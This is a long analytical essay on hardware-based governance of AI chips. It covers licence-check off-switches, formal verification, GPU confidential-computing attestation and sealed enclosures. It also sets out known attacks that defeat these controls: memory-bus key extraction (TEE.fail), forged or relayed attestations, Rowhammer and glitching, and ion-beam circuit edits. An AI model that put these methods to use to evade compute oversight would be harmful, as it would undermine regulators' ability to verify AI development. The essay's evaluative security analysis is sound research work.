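Intel also sold a feature, Anti-Theft Technology, that deliberately disabled computers. It avoided the conflict because the owner chose to activate it, usually through a paid subscription. A 2011 brief from Intel describes how a company's IT department could send a stolen laptop a "poison pill". The laptop then showed only the owner's contact details until someone entered a reactivation code. The lock also hid a piece of data needed to decrypt the hard drive, so a thief who knew the password still couldn't read the files.

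It also worked as a dead man's switch, with a timer in the laptop that could lock the machine after missed check-ins with a central server. eWeek reported that companies could set this policy on Lenovo's ThinkPads. Repeated login failures or signs of tampering could also lock the laptop.

Intel (2013) announced the end of sales of the feature's activation cards. The service closed on 31 March 2015, and Intel ended support for it that December, according to its support article *Error Message*, which gives no reason for the closure.

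The article is for people whose laptop displays a message that the feature has disabled it after detecting an attack. Intel refers them to the security company McAfee or to the laptop's manufacturer, but McAfee had also stopped helping. *Intel Anti-Theft service provider Id:6000* (2020), a discussion on Dell's support forum, quotes a McAfee notice telling customers to remove the product. The notice explains how to unlock a computer, but says that McAfee's staff have no access to customers' unlock passwords.

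Anti-Theft shows that a large chipmaker could build both kinds of shutdown into mass-market computers and sell them to people who controlled the switch. There seem to be no public figures, though, for how many laptops it locked, how many of those were really stolen, or whether an attacker ever misused the poison pill. A few customers complained that it had locked laptops that had not been stolen. One laptop shut down exactly 21 days after its owner replaced the drive and installed a new version of Windows, which matches the default check-in period. These complaints show that false locks could happen, but not how common they were.

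The closure raises a problem for AI chips, which would stop working if their licensing scheme ended and nobody had planned for it. That could happen because the law changed or because the manufacturer went out of business. Running a chip for ten years at 1.7 GHz would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles, or roughly 540 of Petrie's example licences. One enormous final licence wouldn't be enough, because in Petrie's design a restart erases whatever remains. The manufacturer would have to release firmware without the check, and somebody would have to sign it while the keys still existed.

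### How far the comparison holds

Proponents can fairly say that their designs differ from the Management Engine, which is large, secret and often reachable over a network. Petrie's security blocks are tiny by comparison, and an offline licence doesn't need a network.

These differences would rule out several of Intel's problems. The AMT bypass, PLATINUM's file transfers and the denial-of-service flaw of August 2026 all depended on a remote administration service, which a licence check doesn't need. The flaws in SA-00086 were in a large body of firmware, and a small check has less code that could contain such mistakes.

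The boot-ROM flaw occurred even though the boot program is small, fixed in the chip and not reachable over a network, as proponents want. The flaw was in how the program interacted with the hardware around it, and Intel could fully fix it only in new chips. A small security block on a GPU could have the same kind of flaw, because it would also share clocks, power and wiring with the rest of the chip.

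Petrie's security blocks also fit the description "small and auditable" better than his firmware licence does. The licence check could be short, but it would run inside the manufacturer's existing firmware. A serious flaw elsewhere in that firmware could let a smuggler skip the check or let an attacker halt an honest owner's chip, so auditors would have to examine far more than the check.

A privileged subsystem can also gain functions over time. Intel's engine has taken on functions such as copy protection, theft tracking and remote administration because it was a convenient place for anything that had to work below the operating system. A regulator with a secure block on every AI chip would have the same reason to add functions to it. The law could forbid this, but each addition would probably look reasonable on its own.

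### What a machine-checked proof would settle

Formal verification is the best available answer to the objection that extra logic brings extra flaws. It uses mathematics to prove that a program or circuit meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, whereas testers can try only some of the possible inputs.

For a licence block, let *a* be the allowance left on its meter, and let *g* be 1 when the block lets the chip work and 0 when it doesn't. Two properties matter most:

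- For the regulator, whenever *g* = 1, *a* must be greater than 0, so that the chip never works without permission.
- For the owner, whenever *a* is greater than 0, *g* must be 1, so that the chip never stops while it has permission.

An engineer can prove each property by showing that it holds when the chip powers on and that no clock cycle can break it, whatever the inputs. The property then always holds, so no one has to test every possible value of the meter.

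The regulator's property is not enough to protect the owner, because a broken block that never let the chip work would satisfy it. Critics worry mainly about wrongful shutdowns, so a manufacturer that advertised a "formally verified" licence check would have to prove the owner's property too. It would also need to prove that the allowance rises only after a valid new licence, and that the block doesn't leak the owner's data.

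Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most products. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) says that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project.

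Nobody needs to read a billion lines, which would be impossible anyway. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. That would be especially useful in a dispute between parties who distrust one another. If the manufacturer published the design and the proof, a buyer in another country could run the checker without trusting the manufacturer, the regulator or the AI.

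According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running in a mathematical model of a computer. They show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but not that the libraries do everything their users want. A licence block is much smaller than the 123 libraries, but its manufacturer would need to prove more about it.

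Verification engineers therefore now worry more about the specification than the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work is choosing the right model and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the boot-ROM flaw supports their argument. A proof about Intel's boot program might well have assumed that no other component could write to the engine's memory. The checker would have accepted the proof, even though the assumption was false for several hundred microseconds at every start. The model would have exposed the flaw only if it had included the surrounding hardware and the order in which its parts switched on.

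AI tools for verifying hardware are also improving. Drechsler (2026), in *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*, reports a method that did about two and a half times as well as other AI-based methods at generating working circuit designs, and better by a similar factor at generating the properties to check. Because the comparison is with other AI methods, it doesn't show that the circuits are ready for an AI chip.

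Formal verification could answer most of the complexity objection for a small, isolated block with a public design, and cost is no longer a good reason to skip it. It would do less for a check inside a manufacturer's secret firmware, where outsiders couldn't examine the model and every update would need a new proof. It wouldn't stop someone from stealing a signing key or a regulator from refusing a licence unfairly in either case, since the block would still be working as specified. A buyer also couldn't use a proof about the design to confirm that the factory built the chip to that design.

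## Security flaws in trusted execution environments and GPU confidential computing

A licence check determines only whether a chip may run. Many governance proposals also call for evidence from the chip, such as how much computing went into a training run or which firmware the chip is using. Owners would want to supply this evidence without revealing their code, data or trained models. The usual proposed solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs.

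*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. Under chip governance, a regulator would be a kind of customer. Its measuring program would run on somebody else's machine, and the TEE would sign a statement that the program had run unaltered. O'Gara and colleagues hope that auditors could then evaluate a model without direct access to its weights, the numbers that make it up. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes such a system, which attests properties of large generative models using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The design assumes that both chips work as their manufacturers say. Ansari complains that policy papers often invoke TEEs without addressing which attackers they can withstand.

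### How the CPU and the GPU divide the work

An H100 can't run a confidential workload by itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed Nvidia's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, largely by watching it operate, because the company publishes few details. The user's program starts in a confidential virtual machine on the server's CPU. The CPU encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a key hidden from the server's other software, including the hypervisor, which manages all the virtual machines. Intel's current version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs or parts of them.

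The program then sends encrypted work to the GPU, which decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. A firewall inside the GPU blocks the rest of the server from accessing that region, so the GPU leaves the data there unencrypted.

The GPU attests its own identity and firmware, while the CPU attests the software in the virtual machine, including any program that measures a training run. A regulator who wanted to know about the training run would need both attestations and evidence that they came from the same server.

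### From fused key to verified report

Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 proves itself to a verifier, which is a program in the user's confidential virtual machine:

1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Only the GPU's security processor can read the key.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks its firmware and mixes the fused secret with fingerprints of that firmware. The result is a second key pair, the attestation key, which would come out differently if the firmware were different.
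3. The GPU uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, so that a corrupted driver can't supply a false one. It then checks every signature and asks Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
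5. The verifier requests a report. The GPU returns 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, along with the driver and firmware versions, and signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks this signature, downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and give it confidential work.

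Nvidia supplies the fused key, the certificates, the revocation answers and the correct values. A foreign government that relied on these attestation reports would have to trust Nvidia at every step, as well as whoever can give Nvidia orders. Export enforcers badly want to know where a machine is, but Nvidia's attestation doesn't show this, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

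### What Blackwell adds

The H100's first confidential mode gave each virtual machine a single GPU. A later mode allowed several GPUs but left the traffic between them unencrypted to save time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which an operator can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. With confidential computing on, the core arithmetic of AI ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Language-model serving lost 13 to 27% of its throughput, mainly because data moved slowly between the CPU and the GPUs, but software changes recovered much of the loss. These were mostly single runs on borrowed hardware, and both researchers work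 at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. Even so, the results suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off.

The attestation has two gaps that matter for governance. First, it doesn't cover the software that controls the switches between the GPUs, or the routes that software programs into them. An outsider therefore can't yet verify exactly how a group of GPUs is connected, which enforcing a limit on cluster size would require. Second, the attested group is much smaller than a large training run. A developer with 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight would have to attest 12,500 servers, plus the network between them, which Yin and Wang left for later work. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, which should help.

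### Attacks that need only software

Researchers have been breaking trusted execution environments (TEEs) for nearly as long as companies have been selling them. In August 2018, they disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that could read the contents of SGX, Intel's TEE, including the keys that sign attestations. The attacker only needed to run a program on the same computer. Intel responded with new microcode (the firmware inside a CPU), new attestation keys and changes to later processors.

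Newer TEEs have also had security flaws. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and two attacks on TDX in 2024. In February 2025 Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check microcode signatures, which let an attacker with administrator access load malicious microcode. A server's owner has that access without having to break in, unlike an outsider.

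Software flaws can at least be patched, and attestation helps a regulator check that they have been. Attestation reports include version numbers, so the regulator could reject reports from machines without the latest fix. This works only if nobody extracted a machine's keys before the update.

The most thorough public test of Nvidia's own system is also from 2026. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts nearly all the data and commands it exchanges with the CPU but exposes some information about them. Someone who controlled the server could see when certain commands ran, estimate the size of some transfers, and reorder, repeat or drop some commands. The researchers told Nvidia about these flaws and did not report stealing a key or a model. The flaws are modest for a cloud customer but more worrying for a program that is supposed to give a regulator an exact account of a workload, because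 an owner who can make the GPU skip or repeat commands may be able to make the account wrong.

Despite these flaws, the technology can still serve its original purpose. A confidential virtual machine is meant to protect its user even when the hypervisor is hijacked, as happened at the South Korean company NHN Cloud. On 6 December 2026 the company confirmed that intruders had exploited flaws in some Nvidia GPU drivers to break into its hypervisor, according to TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*. Some customers' virtual servers showed signs of communicating with the outside, though the company had not confirmed any leak of personal information.

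### Attacks that disturb voltage or memory

Plundervolt, from December 2019, lowered the voltage of an Intel CPU until SGX made calculation errors, then used those errors to recover encryption keys. The attacker needed administrator access but no equipment, because software could adjust the voltage. Intel released updates that locked the voltage control.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that it flips bits in neighboring rows. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack from the University of Toronto, did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card and could ruin an AI model's accuracy by flipping a single bit. Nvidia recommended error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and available memory.

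The attacks grew much more serious in 2026. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which corrupts the GPU's records of where it stores data. The attacker can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory, and can use flaws in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole computer. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reach the host computer's memory. The GeForge demonstration ended with full control of a machine containing an RTX 3060 gaming card (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). GPUThor, which followed in August, defeated error correction on Nvidia workstation cards and took full control of a computer through an RTX A6000, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) notes that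 Nvidia had by then spent a year recommending error correction as the defense.

These results are limited. The reviewers of *GPUBreach* (2026) noted that it had produced real bit flips and a complete takeover on only one GPU. The A6000 predates Nvidia's confidential computing, so none of the four attacks forged an attestation. The attacks also exploited graphics memory, while the H100 uses a different kind, stacked inside the chip's package. However, Blackwell extends confidential computing to the RTX Pro 6000, which has graphics memory, so that card is an obvious next target.

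The owner of an AI chip already controls the host computer, so he would instead want to change protected data on the GPU. Designers would be safest keeping a licence record or usage meter out of the GPU's ordinary memory, even if the card has error correction.

### Attacks on the memory bus

The most damaging results for chip governance come from attacks that require physical access to the machine. A CPU's memory sits on removable modules, and an attacker can fit a small device between a module and its socket to observe all the data passing between them. In autumn 2025, two teams published attacks of this kind on SGX, WireTap and Battering RAM. Both were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use the older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

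Weeks after WireTap, the same team extended the attack to current servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work. The team extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestations while the server still had "fully trusted" status. They could then sign a report about any software on any machine. They also took signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD server.

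The team used the stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's attestation and presented it alongside a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. Software made by Phala accepted the combination. The team could then run AI workloads unprotected while passing Nvidia's attestation check. The attack did not require breaking into an Nvidia GPU.

The weakness is that these CPUs encrypt memory deterministically. Identical data written to the same place always looks the same once encrypted, so someone observing the memory over time can work out what it contains. SGX on personal computers used a stronger method that avoided this, but it could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that method to protect up to a terabyte.

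Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the encryption hardware, and said publicly that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Servers already sold will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

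### When the owner is the attacker

Both companies have a case, because they sold confidential computing to protect cloud customers from compromised software and dishonest administrators. A large cloud provider also has guards and cameras, and its reputation would suffer if its technicians physically tampered with customers' servers.

Nvidia's threat model is fairly broad. Gu and colleagues write that it covers an attacker who controls the operating system and the server's management controller, replaces the GPU's firmware, taps the connection between CPU and GPU, or pulls the GPU out of its slot. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring.

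Under chip governance, the attacker is the chip's owner, who has years with the machine and can afford to destroy a few chips while he learns. He would first try the attacks that manufacturers excluded from their threat models. Some owners attack their own hardware for fun. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, September 2026) describes how to unlock the full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory on the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia had sold with severe restrictions.

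The exclusion of denial of service matters just as much. A cloud customer whose server stops producing attestations can take the work elsewhere, but a regulator can't, and an owner with something to hide can stop sending reports. If there is no penalty for this, cheating is easy, so the regulator has to treat a missing or failed report as a possible breach. But chips can also fail attestation when their owners have done nothing wrong. Nvidia warned that certain H100-generation GPUs could fail after a routine repair, because shutting off a faulty section of memory changed the measurements and some driver versions did not account for the new values. Nvidia rightly said that this was not a security flaw, but it would have caused an outage if a failed report had automatically stopped the chip.

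Other people, like governance researchers, expect too much of TEEs. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), none of the three chipmakers makes its exclusions prominent. All three recommend TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats. In the same article, the security researcher HD Moore complains that "these features keep getting broken" while vendors continue to sell them for such uses.

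Supporters of on-chip governance have generally been more careful, and O'Gara and colleagues already describe tampering by states as an unsolved problem. The two sides therefore disagree about whether future hardware can resist such tampering, and whether anything useful can be done before it does.

### What a stolen key is worth

Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations and a developer performs 10²⁶. With a stolen attestation key, the developer can sign a report that gives the lower figure and names the approved measuring program, even though that program never ran. The report passes the regulator's check because the check tests only whether the right key signed it.

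The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate so that verifiers reject its signatures, but somebody has to discover the theft first. The TEE.fail researchers needed to observe only one signing operation to extract the Intel key, and the server kept its fully trusted status. A thief could then remove the monitoring device and leave little evidence.

A regulator who recorded which key backed each report could detect a thief using one processor's key for a thousand servers. Owners might object to such a record, since it would let the regulator track individual machines. A careful thief could also avoid detection by stealing a separate key from every server and using it only for that server's reports.

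Revocation also helps only if the replacement key is harder to extract. Intel could fix the Foreshadow flaw and then issue new keys, but after TEE.fail, a new key would go into the same vulnerable hardware, where the owner could extract it again. The manufacturer could revoke every affected model, but millions of honest owners would lose their attestations too. If their operating licences depended on attestation, they could lose the use of their GPUs.

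An owner can also cheat with a genuine report from another machine, as happened with the borrowed Nvidia attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that links an attestation to an internet connection. A user can verify a legitimate server and still send encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven methods of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects systems including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

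Revocation does not stop someone from presenting another machine's attestation report as their own, because the machine that produced it may be working properly. For export control, this means a smuggled GPU in one country could respond to attestation requests relayed through a computer in another. The response would still prove that the GPU exists and runs approved firmware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes identifying a GPU by tiny differences in its memory response times and combining that fingerprint with evidence of its network location. The method uses no key that could be stolen, but it provides a different kind of evidence and does not fix Nvidia's attestation.

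### How far patches, scale and inspection help

Manufacturers have usually fixed software flaws within months, and a new generation of chips can remove hardware flaws. CPUs could return to encryption that gives a different result each time the same data is encrypted, but Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a terabyte of memory still needs research. Another option is to rely less on the CPU. The H100's memory is inside its package, so an attacker has no exposed socket in which to insert a cheap device, and Gu and colleagues think that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. A licence check that runs entirely on the GPU would avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exploited, but a report on the workload would still be vulnerable if the program that measures the workload runs on the CPU.

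Petrie points out that physical attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips, but a rough estimate of the labor makes this less reassuring. Hiding a training run on 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight would require false reports from 1,250 servers. If a technician needed four hours to extract each server's key, the whole job would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. That labor would cost a state very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it had spent on the GPUs.

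The argument from scale also fails if the machines share a key. TEE.fail describes an attack on Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, whose computers all held the same master key inside SGX. Breaking into one computer was enough to expose the entire network's confidential data. To avoid this, a governance scheme would need a separate key for every chip.

Inspection is the strongest reply. After TEE.fail, several services began checking that a machine was in a trusted data centre, and some planned to accept only specific CPUs they knew to be in secure places. A regulator could do the same by registering each CPU and GPU and sealing the servers. Inspectors would vouch for the hardware, and attestation would cover the software it runs between their visits, which they can't see by looking at a server.

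But an owner needs the device in place only briefly, so an inspector who visits twice a year could find a normal-looking server whose key was stolen months before. The seals would have to go on before the owner was first alone with the server, and would have to show reliably whether anyone had opened it. Ansari argues for this tamper-evident standard over the much harder goal of tamper-proof hardware.

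### Which governance uses survive

The evidence is worst for uses in which a determined owner is alone with the machine.

| Use of attestation | Who might cheat | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| A customer checks a cloud provider's GPUs | An intruder or a rogue administrator | Well, with prompt updates and a building the customer trusts |
| A developer reports its training runs to its own government | The developer | Fairly well, alongside inspections and legal penalties |
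| An auditor tests a model without seeing its weights | The developer, by substituting another model | Fairly well, on the same conditions |
| An exporter checks on chips it has sold | A smuggler | It can show that a chip exists and what firmware it runs, but not where it is |
| Rival states verify a treaty | A government | Poorly, unless inspectors control access to the servers |

Domestic reporting is more reliable than the technical record alone would suggest because a developer that cheats risks more than a revoked key. Forging reports for a thousand servers would take deliberate physical work by many employees, any of whom could tell the authorities. The company also could not claim that its staff had attached recording devices to the memory by accident, as it might with an error in its accounts.

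A government that cheated on a treaty could keep its technicians quiet, and no court could punish it. With current hardware, the other side's confidence would depend almost entirely on its inspectors, and a state that refused to admit them could still send a complete set of valid signatures.

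## Designs meant to resist an owner who tampers with the chip

Chipmakers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their security promises. Two designs from 2025 are meant mainly to resist those attacks. Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the licence check across the whole chip, so that nobody can remove it by cutting in one place. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the check in a separate processor and seals that processor and the AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure.

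### A lock in thousands of places

Each security block in the off-switch has a random-number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, a counter for the usage allowance, and a small piece of logic that the chip needs. That logic could be as simple as a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. The block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block's logic does nothing.
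2. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

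The signature check takes up most of the space in each block. Engineers have built compact circuits for it with about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks would use the 0.5% of an H100's transistors given earlier.

The design is mainly meant to resist a secret project with about $1 billion and strong hardware skills but no government backing. A state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds is the harder case. In both cases, the design aims to protect 10,000 or more chips, so an expensive method that unlocks only a few would not defeat it.

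An attacker could edit the chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut and add wires on a finished chip. Having many blocks makes this attack much slower. If each edit took an hour, disabling 5,000 blocks would take one machine about seven months, and doing the same to 10,000 chips would take some 5,700 machine-years. These estimates hold only if the blocks share no wire that would let one edit unlock them all. Petrie also proposes placing the security circuits next to the logic they guard, so that a slip of the beam would ruin the chip.

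Petrie adds that the features of modern AI chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve. jonathan h, who posted a recruitment notice for the enclosure company TamperSec on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. Names like "3nm" are brands, not measurements. jonathan h puts the spacing of an H100's finest wires at 24 nanometres, and a common type of ion beam can edit features as small as about 7 nanometres. TamperSec benefits if people think bare chips are vulnerable, but the objection is plausible. If it is right, a chip is better protected by the number of edits an attacker must make than by how small those edits are.

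A cheaper attack is glitching, in which a brief voltage disturbance or a laser pulse makes a circuit skip a check. Petrie argues that glitches are unreliable, so an attacker could hardly make thousands of separate blocks skip the check. That is true of a single attempt, but the attacker can repeat the glitch on the blocks where it failed. If it works on any given block half the time, and each block keeps the allowance it wrongly accepted, hardly any of the 10,000 blocks would still be enforcing the check after about 14 rounds. The more important defence is therefore another of Petrie's suggestions, a detector in each block that resets the allowance when it senses a glitch.

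An owner might also rewrite a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block guards. To prevent this, auditors would check the chip's layout to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks.

### Blocks that do not depend on the same assumptions

Petrie sketches several kinds of block that could be mixed on each chip. Some would use other signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. This partly answers the doubts about elliptic curves, since breaking one algorithm would unlock only the blocks that use it.

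A second kind makes each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licences the block has used. It has no random-number generator, because outsiders find it hard to verify that such a generator is random. The block records the count in antifuses, which are links that a high voltage can permanently connect. Daily licences for five years need about 2,000 antifuses.

A third kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 of them at random, and a valid licence must contain their values. After 100 licences, enough for five years of monthly renewals and some restarts, an eavesdropper could know half the bits. Petrie calculates that the attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits, which takes 2²⁵ tries, or a year at one per second.

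That estimate may be too generous. If the block asks for a different 50 bits after each failure, the attacker will sometimes know more of them than usual. For each bit, the chance of knowing it or guessing it correctly is ¾, so a try succeeds with probability (¾)⁵⁰, or about once in 1.8 million. At two seconds a try, breaking the block would take about six weeks on average. The block would need more secret bits or a longer delay after each failure, and the change would have to be made before the chips are sold, because it can't be made afterward.

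### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious device, a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can inspect all the data and instructions that go in or out. It could certify that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. It could also enforce rules, for example by halting a training run that exceeded a limit. It could act as a dead man's switch too, blocking the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so.

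The enclosure protects both processors. Manufacturers have sealed cryptographic processors in this way for decades, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains how they could adapt the method. A fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and a sensor continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. Other sensors monitor for voltage glitches, lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps the sensors running when the machine is unplugged.

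When the sensors detect an attack, the enclosure wipes its secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false reports. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

An alternative design that needs no battery derives the chip's secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall. Opening the wall changes them and destroys the key. But measuring the wall can take seconds, and some attacks are faster. Losing the key also doesn't disable the chip unless the chip needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware, in order to run. A single employee who leaked that firmware would unlock every chip that used it.

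Sealed AI chips differ from older sealed devices mainly in how much heat they produce. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the enclosure wall without leaving a hole that tools could fit through. One proposal passes air through metal-coated foam with no straight path inside. Another keeps the liquid in a closed loop and exchanges heat at the wall.

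How well such an enclosure would work against a state is unclear. In April 2025, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the standard was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. The top rating therefore doesn't show whether an enclosure would resist one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

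### What the two designs leave exposed

Ansari finds a different weakness in each design. The off-switch has no hardened boundary, so its blocks are exposed across the chip, and 40,000 transistors seem too few once designers add protection against glitches and side channels, which leak information through a circuit's power use, timing or radio emissions. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that this protection takes chip area, power and design effort.

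The transistor counts support Ansari's point about the individual block, since the signature check alone uses 36,000 of the block's 40,000 transistors. The added size matters less for the chip as a whole, because even if protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100.

The criticism about side channels is also weaker than the one about glitches. A side-channel attacker measures a circuit's power use to steal a secret, but a block that only checks signatures holds no secret, because the private key stays with the authoriser. Blocks that store secret keys or bits need masking, and every kind of block needs protection from glitches.

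FlexHEG concentrates its defences in one place, which makes them easier to strengthen but creates a single point of failure. An attacker who gets through the wall without setting off the sensors has only one guarantee processor to defeat. Ansari adds that no one has published how much passing all of a chip's data through that processor would slow the chip. *Technical Options* gives a rough estimate that one part of the work, encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs, would take about 3% of the H100's computing power.

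The off-switch also creates a small channel through which data could leak. Each chip's nonces total about 10 kilobytes, and Petrie accepts that operators of isolated data centres may not want to let them leave the site. Well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an operator can't tell whether a hostile chip has hidden secrets in its nonces. Blocks that count licences would avoid this problem, because anyone can check that the next number is the expected one.

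### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari sorts the attackers that such hardware would face into three tiers.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding licence costs or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, mistakes in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded group in a permissive country | Also glitches and side-channel measurements on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than complying |
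| A state with a chip-analysis laboratory | Also circuit editing, probing and complete reverse engineering | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

In principle, existing techniques such as secure boot can stop the company. The group in the middle row is the one a 40,000-transistor block might not stop. Ansari thinks even states couldn't afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a state corrupting the supply chain.

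Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence, the standard that nuclear inspectors use. A government may be able to break into its own chips, but it shouldn't be able to do so at scale without leaving traces. This is much easier to achieve than a chip that can't be broken into, and layers of ordinary protection help. *Technical Options* suggests combining seals with the cameras that data centres already have. Researchers have reportedly defeated some old arms-control seals, but doing so unseen on most of the machines in a building is harder.

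Tamper evidence works when someone will inspect the chip and the owner fears being caught. A domestic AI developer meets both conditions, as does a state that wants to appear to be keeping a treaty. Neither condition holds for a smuggler, whom no inspector will visit, or for a government that openly abandons a treaty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise says that tamper evidence is enough to verify what an owner has done, but that a promise about future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can bypass the rule.

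The comparison between cheating and complying also doesn't apply to smugglers, because they can't comply however much they spend. Unlocking a chip is worthwhile for them if the unlocked chip is worth more than it costs to unlock. A $1 billion project that unlocked 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip, over three times the $30,000 price assumed earlier. If the project's method worked on a million chips, the cost would be $1,000 each. A lock that isn't worth breaking when few chips have it can therefore become worth breaking once every chip does.

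### Why a stronger lock is harder to repair

Critics can object that these defences prevent an honest owner, as well as a smuggler, from restarting a chip, since the chip can't distinguish between them.

The off-switch's allowances return to zero at every restart, so a data centre that loses power while the licensing service is down stays off until the service recovers. Licences saved in advance could help in Petrie's 2024 firmware design, but they can't here because each block has a new nonce after the restart that nobody has signed.

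This needn't be rare. If the service were down for one day a year, and each of 1,000 data centres lost power once a year, about three of them would lose power that day by chance alone. A storm or a war could also cause both at once.

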